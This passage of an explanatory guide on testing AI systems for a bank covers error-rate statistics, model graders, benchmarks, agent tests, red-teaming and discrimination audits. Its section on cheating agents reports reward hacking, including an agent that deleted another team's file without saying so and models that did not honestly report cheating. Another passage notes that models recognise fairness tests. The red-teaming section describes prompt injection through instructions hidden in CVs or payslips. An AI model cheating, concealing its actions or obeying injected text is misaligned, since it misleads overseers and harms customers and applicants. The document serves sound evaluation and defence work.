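| Moderate | Right fee, but no mention of the premium exemption | 2% |
| Serious | Wrong amount, or "no fee" when there is one | 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Critical | Another customer's account details | None in the test, plus controls outside the model |

Before setting these limits, the bank should find out how often call-centre staff get the same questions wrong. If staff make serious errors in 3% of answers, a chatbot that makes them in 1% would be an improvement, although it could repeat the same mistake to thousands of customers before anyone noticed.

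The bank should set the limits and the number of questions in advance, because a team that keeps adding questions until the chatbot passes will eventually get a lucky result. If the vendor corrects the errors found in the test, the bank needs new questions for the next round, because passing the old ones may only show that the vendor corrected those particular answers.

#### The other two tools

The bank has no equivalent of the fee schedule for checking the ranking tool's output. Experienced recruiters often disagree about who is a strong candidate, so the bank could have three of them assess the same applications independently and use only the cases where they agree. It must also decide which kind of mistake matters more. The network's guide says a hiring application might prioritise finding all the strong candidates or filtering out the unqualified ones, depending on the business. If recruiters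 read only the top 50 of 600 applications, they will miss a strong candidate ranked 51st, while a weak application ranked 50th takes a recruiter only a few minutes to read. The bank needs a separate analysis to find out whether the tool makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

For the loan assistant, the bank can use the validator's checks on payslips and past loans.

### How much a clean result proves

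Suppose the chatbot answers 500 questions without a serious error. Its true rate of serious errors could still be above zero, because the test may not have included the questions it gets wrong. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* answers in a row without a serious error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately 3/*n*. For 500 questions, the bound is 0.6%, so the bank can be fairly confident that the chatbot makes fewer than 6,000 serious errors per million answers, but the test can't support a much stronger claim.

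To show an error rate below 1%, the bank needs about 300 questions if it finds no errors, 475 if it finds one and 630 if it finds two. A bank that expects a few errors should plan a larger test from the start. This method is impractical for proving very low rates, such as the one Pieces Technologies advertised.

The same caution applies when the bank compares two vendors. If one chatbot makes 10 errors in 500 answers, its measured error rate is 2%, but its true rate could plausibly be between about 1.1% and 3.6%, so a competitor with 14 errors in 500 answers may be no worse.

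NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, because a different selection of questions would have given a different result. NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The bank cares about generalized accuracy, because its customers will also ask questions that were not among the 500 it tested.

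#### Repeated tries

The chance of at least one error grows with each repeated answer, as it does with each step an agent takes. A chatbot with a 95% chance of being right on each independent try has a 66% chance of being right eight times in a row (0.95<sup>8</sup>).

The calculation is wrong if the tries are not independent. Two chatbots could each score 95%, one with a 5% chance of error on every question and the other always right on 95% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. If a tester asks each question eight times, the first chatbot gets all eight answers right on 66% of the questions, and the second on 95%. The second is also easier to fix, because the bank can identify the topics it gets wrong and send questions about them to staff.

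Models fail some questions every time and others only sometimes. In Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, each kind accounted for roughly half of the shortfall in consistency. NIST compared two sets of questions on which models averaged roughly 83%. A model's results on any one question were more consistent for word problems about simple tables than for questions about whether an argument was logically valid.

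Repeating a question therefore helps measure consistency but is a poor substitute for asking more questions. Suppose the bank asks 50 questions ten times each and gets 500 correct answers. If the system always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, the bank has made only 50 independent observations, and the upper bound on the error rate is 6%, rather than the 0.6% that 500 independent observations would give.

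Errors can also share a cause. One outdated page in the bank's document store could make every answer about foreign withdrawals wrong, and a hundred questions that don't draw on that page would not detect the problem. A sensible test plan for the fee chatbot would include several hundred different questions covering every section of the schedule, with perhaps a fifth of them asked five or more times in different words.

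### Grading by another language model

Asking 600 questions five times each produces 3,000 answers. At two minutes per answer, one person would need 100 hours to grade them, and the bank would have to repeat the work after every important change. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model as the grader. It receives the question, the chatbot's answer, the reference answer and the grading rules, and returns a verdict. In Kelly and colleagues' study, for example, a Google model returned yes or no for each answer, following written rules such as those for number formats and units.

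In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that model graders tended to favour longer answers, the answer in a particular position when comparing two, and sometimes answers written by the same model. Those models are old, but Kelly and colleagues still list possible bias towards models from the grader's own provider as a limitation of their study. Ideally, the bank should not use the model behind its chatbot as the grader. It should also include some short correct answers and some long, confident wrong ones in its checks.

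Using a different model as the grader does not make the check fully independent. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies often failed the same questions. In one group of four similar questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. A grader that has to work out the right fee may make the same mistake as the chatbot, so it needs the reference answer.

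#### Checking the grader

To check the grader, the bank can have two employees grade 300 answers without seeing its grades. Suppose they find 285 correct and 15 wrong. The grader accepts 5 of the wrong answers and rejects 3 of the correct ones, so it agrees with the employees on 292 of 300, or 97%. Despite this high agreement, the grader missed a third of the wrong answers. A grader that accepted every answer would have agreed with the employees 95% of the time.

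The bank should therefore measure the two kinds of mistake separately, and it needs more than 15 wrong answers to do that well. It could add known errors to the sample, such as answers based on last year's fees. Employees can then review everything the grader rejects and a random sample of what it accepts.

Published checks of graders often look for only one type of error. Kelly and colleagues had another model re-examine the answers that a grader had failed, and found that only 3% might have been correct or defensible. This is good evidence that the grader rarely rejected correct answers, but it does not show how often the grader accepted wrong ones.

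Graders also agree more on some things than on others. When Kelly and colleagues had two models classify why answers had failed, the models chose the same cause in 84% of cases. But one model labelled 19% of the failed answers as hedging (expressing doubt or offering alternatives), and the other only 13%. The bank can probably trust a well-checked grader to judge whether an answer contains "€3", but should keep people involved in judging whether the wording would mislead a customer. Some checks, such as comparing two amounts, need only a few lines of ordinary software rather than a language model.

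The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that evaluators who automate grading may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a bank that tests only whether its chatbot states fee amounts correctly may release one that can't help customers understand why they were charged.

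### Why general benchmarks transfer poorly

Vendors often quote a model's scores on public benchmarks. These scores are easy to obtain and help a bank rule out weak models, but they are much less useful for predicting how a finished product will perform at the bank.

A test may lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its name suggests. A "reasoning" benchmark made of school mathematics problems, for example, may mostly measure skill at school mathematics. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. A test may also lack external validity, meaning that its results don't carry over to real use. A sound test of arithmetic may not predict whether a chatbot will apply a €3 minimum fee when answering an angry customer's misspelled question.

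Contamination can also inflate scores. If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Evaluators reduce this risk by keeping questions private. In 2026, NIST started a programme to test models on unseen data, initially for models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The bank faces less of this risk because its customers' emails have probably never been published.

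Popular benchmarks also become so easy that they no longer separate good models from better ones. Stricter scoring can reveal the differences again. In Kelly and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when models had to be right on every try. A bank that compared only single-try scores would have seen a fairly small difference.

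#### Settings and kinds of error

The score can depend heavily on how much intermediate text the model generates before answering (its "thinking"). Providers let customers set this amount, and lower settings are usually cheaper and faster. In Kelly and colleagues' test, moving from the highest setting they used to a low one cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency score from 68% to 35%, while Gemini 4 Neon's score barely changed. A vendor could truthfully quote a score from the highest setting and run the bank's chatbot on a low one, so the bank should ask which setting it is buying and test that one.

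Some of the study's other results matter for the bank's products, even though its questions had nothing to do with banking:

- People and models found different things difficult. Reading text in images was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models, so a loan officer may not expect the assistant to misread a scanned payslip.
- Many wrong answers were near misses. In 40% of the failures examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. One wrong digit in an income can change a loan decision.
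- In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. If most banks charge for a service and this one doesn't, the chatbot may give the usual answer.

These results are more useful as a list of things to test than as a forecast of the bank's error rates.

#### US guidance on benchmarks

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a voluntary draft guide to benchmark tests, published in January 2026 for readers that include companies deploying AI. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) explains that benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and are less suited to tasks that are subjective or involve people. A benchmark could therefore test an AI's answers to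 questions about fees, at least until the fees change, but would be less suited to testing how a loan officer works with an AI's recommendations.

The draft asks evaluators to report how uncertain their scores are and to avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. It also warns that a model with internet access during a test might look up the answers. A buyer could ask a vendor what the benchmark measures, how wide the margin of error is, and whether the model could search the web during the test.

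The Princeton researchers welcomed the draft but wanted it to treat reliability as a separate goal. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a system's confidence matches its results) and safety when the system fails. In their tests of 14 models, agents often handled technical faults well but failed when someone reworded a request. Most agents could not predict which tasks they would get wrong, which is a problem for any bank that plans to let its chatbot decide when to call a human.

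*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which NIST published as a draft in August, offers a four-stage method for companies that need to design their own test around their goals. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation".

### Tests of agents that take action

When a bank's chatbot handles a fee refund, it has to reply politely and accurately, credit the right amount to the right account, and issue the refund only if the bank's policy allows it.

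The best-known tests of this kind are the τ-bench ("tau-bench") family. The original has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline, and a later version adds a telecoms company. As Rabanser and colleagues describe it, a language model plays a customer with an identity, a history and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent gets a rulebook and tools to search and change the company's database.

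According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes only if it leaves the database in the correct state and gives the customer the necessary information. Software checks the agent's replies for that information by searching for particular strings of text. The bank could build the same kind of test with a copy of its account system. A simulated customer might insist that the bank charged a €3 fee twice when it did so only once. The agent would fail if it refunded the €3, even if it explained the charge correctly.

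*τ-bench* (2024) concluded that agents at the time lacked the consistency and rule-following needed for real applications. Models have improved greatly since then, but the Princeton researchers found that reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy in models released up to late 2025. A vendor that quotes a τ-bench score should state the version, the number of runs per task and whether the score requires success on one run or on every run. The original τ-bench also contains grading errors, which can make a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

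#### Simulated customers

Simulated customers let companies run thousands of test conversations overnight, but they don't behave quite like real ones. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) says they tend to be too cooperative and calls this "benevolence bias". Real customers forget dates, change the subject and lose their temper. Some researchers now build simulated customers that insist, manipulate or act in bad faith.

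*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reran 165 τ-bench tasks with people in place of the simulated customers. It kept the agent and the scoring the same, so that any difference came from the customers. The people and the simulations behaved differently. *Lost in Simulation* also describes simulated users as unreliable stand-ins for people.

Simulations are still good for finding failures, because a refund that breaks the rules is a problem no matter who asked for it. They are much weaker evidence of a success rate. The bank could use simulations to find and fix faults, then have a few hundred volunteers try the system before it reports any success rate to its board.

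The simulated customer should also have no access to the answers. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test environment in which the customer model cannot use the agent's tools or see how the software will grade the task. Every agent is tested with the same customer model, so differences in scores don't come from an easier customer.

#### Agents that cheat

An agent may also reach the measured goal in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which testers asked an agent to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

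The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with repeated runs. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on average, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The two Gemini models come from the same company, so a provider's name is a poor guide to how its models behave.

Averages like these can hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. A model would also score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If that scenario resembled the bank's refunds, the model might cheat often when handling them, despite its low average. The bank should look at the results for individual scenarios as well as the ranking.

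The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in an earlier study, and reported in 2026 that every model it had tested for this behaviour had attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models. The tasks were offensive cybersecurity exercises with explicit rules, which are very different from customer service, and stronger models have since come out.

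The cheating found in these studies matters to a bank because it inflates a model's benchmark scores and, in a deployed agent, may make a measure look good while harming the business. If the bank's instructions emphasise resolving complaints quickly, the chatbot might close cases without solving them or grant refunds that the policy forbids. AISI also found that models did not reliably report their cheating when asked, so the bank should check the account records after each test and not rely on the agent's own summary.

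Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Treating it as a warning is a reasonable precaution, but the tests don't establish how closely behaviour in the two settings is linked. An agent might be more or less careful with a bank account than with a storage folder, and a bank can only find out by testing the agent on accounts.

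### Red-teaming and prompt injection

Ordinary tests sample what customers usually do. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail, for example by getting it to reveal private data, break the refund policy or insult a customer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft set of definitions from NIST, classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories are useful for planning a red-team exercise, because a customer at home and a former employee of the vendor have very different opportunities to attack the system.

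Prompt injection is the attack most specific to language models. The model receives the bank's instructions and outside material, such as a customer's message or an uploaded document, as one stream of text. If the outside material contains instructions, the model may follow them. All three of the bank's systems read text written by strangers. A job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the ranking tool to favour them, and a loan applicant could hide a similar one in a payslip.

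No known filter stops every such attempt, so the bank should also limit the damage a successful attempt can do. Ordinary software outside the model can cap refunds at €20, require the customer to log in and block access to anyone else's account. The model then cannot grant a €5,000 refund, whatever instructions it follows. The red team should test these limits as well as the model's replies.

Red-team results don't support the same statistics as a random sample of questions, because attackers choose methods that work and try again when they fail. If an attack succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Gray Swan's figures for resistance to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so a low percentage doesn't mean a persistent attacker will fail.

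A statement that "the red team found no serious problems" is also close to meaningless without details. The bank should ask who did the testing, for how long, on which version, with what access and towards what goals. Two employees testing for an afternoon will probably find less than a large public competition. Gray Swan runs such competitions and uses the attacks they produce in its own tests. When the red team finds a weakness, the bank should test variations of the attack after the repair, because a filter may block only the exact wording the testers reported.

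Even a thorough red-team exercise covers only the attacks people thought of. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updates. A clean red-team report is therefore a reason to launch with sensible limits, but the bank still has to monitor the system afterwards.

### Singapore's pilot with real applications

Most published research tests models in isolation, but the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a project that Singapore organised to test finished products. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's government agency for digital technology and media. The project, called the Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025 and paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They came from Singapore and eight other places,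 and worked in ten industries, including banking and health care.

The project's rules made it unusually relevant to deployers. According to the AI Verify Foundation, each application had to be in use or intended for use, the testers had to examine the whole application and not just its model, and the testing firm could not be the organisation that built or deployed it. The applications included chatbots, document search, summaries, translation, data extraction and multi-step agents. Of the seventeen applications, twelve served staff and five served outside users. A person was involved in the process in twelve of the seventeen.

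The participants cared most about accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use, and harmful content. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. Most tests used questions written for the application, and many teams added red-teaming or simulations for unusual cases. People and language models were the most common graders.

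The foundation drew four lessons, and all of them apply to the bank's chatbot:

- Choose risks that matter for the particular use. For this chatbot, wrong fees and unauthorised refunds matter more than its knowledge of history.
- Expect to create test data. None of the participants had a suitable set ready, and making one took work by both people and AI.
- Test the steps inside the application as well as the final answer. If the chatbot gives the wrong fee, the bank needs to know whether the document search found the wrong page or the model misread the right one.
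- Use language models as graders, but design them carefully and check them against people.

EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the pilot also found human experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results. This makes testing expensive for small companies. A bank can automate a test of 3,000 questions about fees, but someone who understands its products still has to decide which mistakes are serious.

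Like the deployers Fathom interviewed, the participants were probably more careful than average. The summary describes their methods and lessons but gives no error rates before and after testing, so it is good evidence of what experienced teams find practical but much weaker evidence that their applications became safer. The OECD's entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) records that Singapore has since turned the pilot into a continuing programme. The programme could eventually provide those error rates if participants publish their results.

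## Statistical audits for discrimination

Accuracy tests can fail to show whether a tool's mistakes fall more heavily on some groups. The bank's ranking tool could find good candidates quite reliably and still turn away capable women more often than capable men. Auditors mainly check for this by comparing how often each group passes, or by changing one detail of an application, such as the name, and seeing whether the result changes.

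### The impact ratio

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply to the bank in a year, and the tool passes 120 of the men and 66 of the women on to recruiters. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio for women, which is their rate divided by the men's, is 0.73.

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 (NT Lakis, *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*). *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

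The ratio takes no account of chance, so auditors also divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>)]

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the pass rates of the two groups, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the pass rate for both groups combined. For the bank, *p* is 26.6%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points and *z* is about 2.4. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur less than 2% of the time, so most statisticians would call it significant.

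Suppose only 70 people had applied and the tool had passed 12 of 40 men and 7 of 30 women. The ratio is 0.78, which is also below four-fifths, but *z* is only about 0.6, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. One more successful woman would have raised the ratio to 0.89. The bank can't tell from such a small sample whether the tool is biased.

### Why a ratio above 0.8 proves little

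With enough applicants, a ratio well above 0.8 can still reflect a real difference. If the tool passes 6,000 of 20,000 men and 4,050 of 15,000 women, the ratio is 0.90 but *z* is about 6, and 450 more women would have passed at the men's rate. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts passes or rejections. A tool that passes 98% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.92, yet it rejects women five times as often as men.

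Equal pass rates don't prove equal treatment. If the women who apply are better qualified on average than the men, a fair tool should pass a larger share of them, so a ratio of 1.0 between women's and men's pass rates would be a reason to suspect bias against women.

The law doesn't treat a ratio of 0.8 as a safe limit. A woman can show that the bank rejected her because of her sex even if women as a group do well. Nor is a ratio of 0.73 automatically unlawful, because the bank may be able to justify what the tool measures as necessary for the job.

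The rule is losing official standing in the United States. A Justice Department legal opinion of 9 June 2026 concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it has sent the proposal to the White House for review. The EEOC appears not to have published a final rule by early December. However, on 24 June the White House's regulatory office extended the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

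Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers. Their concern is reasonable, because even if an employer stops comparing selection rates, rejected applicants can still have an expert compare them for a lawsuit.

### Choices that change the result

An auditor can often get quite different ratios from the same tool, partly because the result depends on which stage of hiring they measure. For tools that score applicants, New York City's bias audit law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 300 men and 300 women apply, and 156 men and 144 women score above it. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.92. But if recruiters open only the top 50 applications, 33 from men and 17 from women, the ratio at the stage that matters is 0.52.

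Combining different jobs can even reverse the result:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology jobs | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Branch jobs | 60 of 100 (60%) | 126 of 300 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | Women pass more often |

Women have a lower pass rate than men for both kinds of job but a higher one overall, because most of them applied for the jobs that are easier to get. Combining groups of people can also hide a problem. Suppose four groups are the same size, and the tool passes 30% of white women and Black men but only 20% of white men and Black women. Men and women then have equal pass rates, and so do Black and white applicants. The gap shows up only when the rates are broken down by sex and race together.

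New York City also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. This helps when each has few applicants, but readers may learn little about any one employer from the result, because employers set different cut-offs and advertise different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in a published audit came from the employer that published it. They found reports from an airline, a bank, a drug company and a retailer that seemed to share results from the same analyses.

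If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. Some of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined used test data badly. In one, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the audit could not show how the tool treats people. Test data can be useful if the applications are realistic and the tool itself scores them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the law also allows auditors to leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the omission. An employer could therefore calculate the ratio for several periods and publish the best one. The bank should choose the stage, jobs, period and groups before anyone calculates a result, and keep a record of those choices.

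#### Missing data on sex and ethnicity

Many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity. Leaving these applicants out of the audit is simplest, but the result can be misleading if they differ from the others. It is safer to calculate how much they could change the result.

Suppose another 100 people applied to the bank without stating their sex, and 25 of them passed. If those 25 were all men and the 75 who failed were all women, 34.1% of men and 17.6% of women would have passed, a ratio of 0.52. If the 25 were all women and the 75 were all men, 28.0% of women and 25.3% of men would have passed. So women might have done much worse than the ratio of 0.73 that the bank calculated from the other 700 applicants suggests, or they might have done better than men.

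Gerchick and colleagues applied a similar method to published New York City audits, 83% of which lacked data on sex or race for some applicants. They assigned all of these applicants to one group at a time and left the other groups' rates unchanged. In this worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% under the assumption that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, which nobody can check with the published data.

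Auditors can also estimate ethnicity. Lenders in the United States, which generally may not ask for it except on mortgage applications, often use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group and adjusts this for where the applicant lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

For example, suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the applicant has a 67% probability of being Black. The auditor then adds up these probabilities across all applicants to estimate each group's pass rate.

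The estimates can be biased in ways that make the audit misstate the gap between groups. For example, a Black applicant in a mostly white, wealthy area will count largely as white and may also be more likely to get a loan. The method also can't estimate age or disability. In the EU, an estimate of someone's ethnicity is probably sensitive data too, so the bank would need the AI Act's new permission for bias checks.

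The best solution to missing demographic data is to ask more applicants for it and explain why, on a form hidden from the tool and the recruiters. Missing data can also weaken a case in court, as Workday argues about the missing ages in *Mobley v. Workday*.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, has produced the largest public collection of statistical audits for discrimination. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

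These figures don't necessarily show widespread lawbreaking, because an employer with no report may not have breached the law. Some employers don't use such a tool, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others stopped using theirs when the law came in. An employer may also have decided that the law doesn't cover the way its recruiters use the score, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer that does comply may have posted its report where the students didn't find it, or sent its notices by email.

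The employer might instead be breaking the law, either because it doesn't know the law exists or because it saw a bad result and decided not to publish it. *Null Compliance* calculates a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year, which is less than a discrimination suit could cost. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, so researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not the ones that break the law.

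Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In the smaller *Null Compliance* collection, 96% of ratios were above 0.8. These results are more consistent than they seem, because that collection had 386 ratios in 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report. If 4% of ratios are below 0.8, a report with 30 ratios will contain about one low ratio on average.

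The low ratios don't show how many tools discriminate. An audit that compares many small groups will probably find some low ratios by chance, and employers with the worst results had the strongest reason not to publish them. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and auditors often left out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants under this rule.

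In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires. The arithmetic is simple, but the data and definitions behind it are often poor. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an audit firm, list data requirements and data reliability among the problems they met when they automated these audits.

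#### Weak enforcement and a new commissioner

In a December 2025 audit, New York State's comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

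The word "potential" matters because the comptroller's team could not be certain without also knowing how each company used its software. The comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, says the department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. A regulator most needs to find these employers but can't do so by looking for published reports.

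DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. DCI sells these audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. But the department has since gained resources. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. A bank that has decided the law doesn't apply to its ranking tool should have evidence of how its recruiters actually use the scores.

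### Experiments that change the name

Economists have long sent employers fictitious applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's identity, such as a name. Patrick Kline and colleagues (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to US companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 language models a similar test. Each model acted as a hiring manager, read a real job advertisement and a candidate's profile, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The profiles came in 24,024 pairs, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, answered "yes" to only the white name in 953 pairs and to only the Black name in 443. The difference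 of 510 is 2.1% of all pairs, about the same gap as in the experiment with human employers.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear preference by race or gender. The study describes this as a reversal between generations, but its evidence about the older generation comes from a single model. A preference for Black or female applicants is no more lawful than a preference for white or male applicants.

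In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction. To check that their method could find bias, the researchers planted disparities in some rankings, and the method reliably detected the larger ones. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty larger than about a twentieth of a position for Black names. The limits were looser for lending and triage, and each area had only twelve basic applications.

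In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%, a gap in the opposite direction from most of Gao and colleagues' newer models. Besides the name, though, the versions differed in pronouns and typically gendered descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

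A follow-up with 300 résumés separated these effects. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four. A bank that tested names alone would therefore miss part of the gap. It is unclear whether that part is discrimination, because the models may have treated the descriptions as information about skills. Still, if real women use male-coded descriptions less often than men, they would get lower estimates. Some of the models tested, including GPT-3.5, are old.

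#### Why the results disagree

These studies used different models, and model biases change between versions. The studies also tested different tasks. A model that shows no bias when selecting people for interviews could still suggest lower salaries for women.

An audit's result can also depend on how the prompts signal group membership. A name, for example, can suggest education and income as well as race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. The size and even the direction of the apparent bias varied with the signal.

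Models may also recognise when they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of an application that differed only in the name, the models always ranked them equally. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race. The models usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias when asked what it was for. When the researchers instead mixed names among applications of varying quality, the models stopped giving ties and only 2% of their answers mentioned such a test. The order of the candidates affected the ranking at least as much as any demographic difference the study measured, though the gap between the two effects could be due to chance.

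Realistic prompts can reveal biases that simple ones miss. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective. As Keita and colleagues report, simple instructions against bias stopped working once these details were added, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. A vendor's test with a short, neutral prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the tool will behave with the bank's job advertisements and instructions.

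The bank could take 500 past applications, remove personal details and create a male and a female version of each. It would add each version separately to the same pool of other applicants, in random order, and check whether it reached the top 50. If 20 applications succeed only as a man's and 10 only as a woman's, this suggests a gap of two percentage points in men's favor. But a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so the bank should test more applications before drawing a conclusion. It should also run some identical applications twice to see how often the result changes.

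### What each method misses

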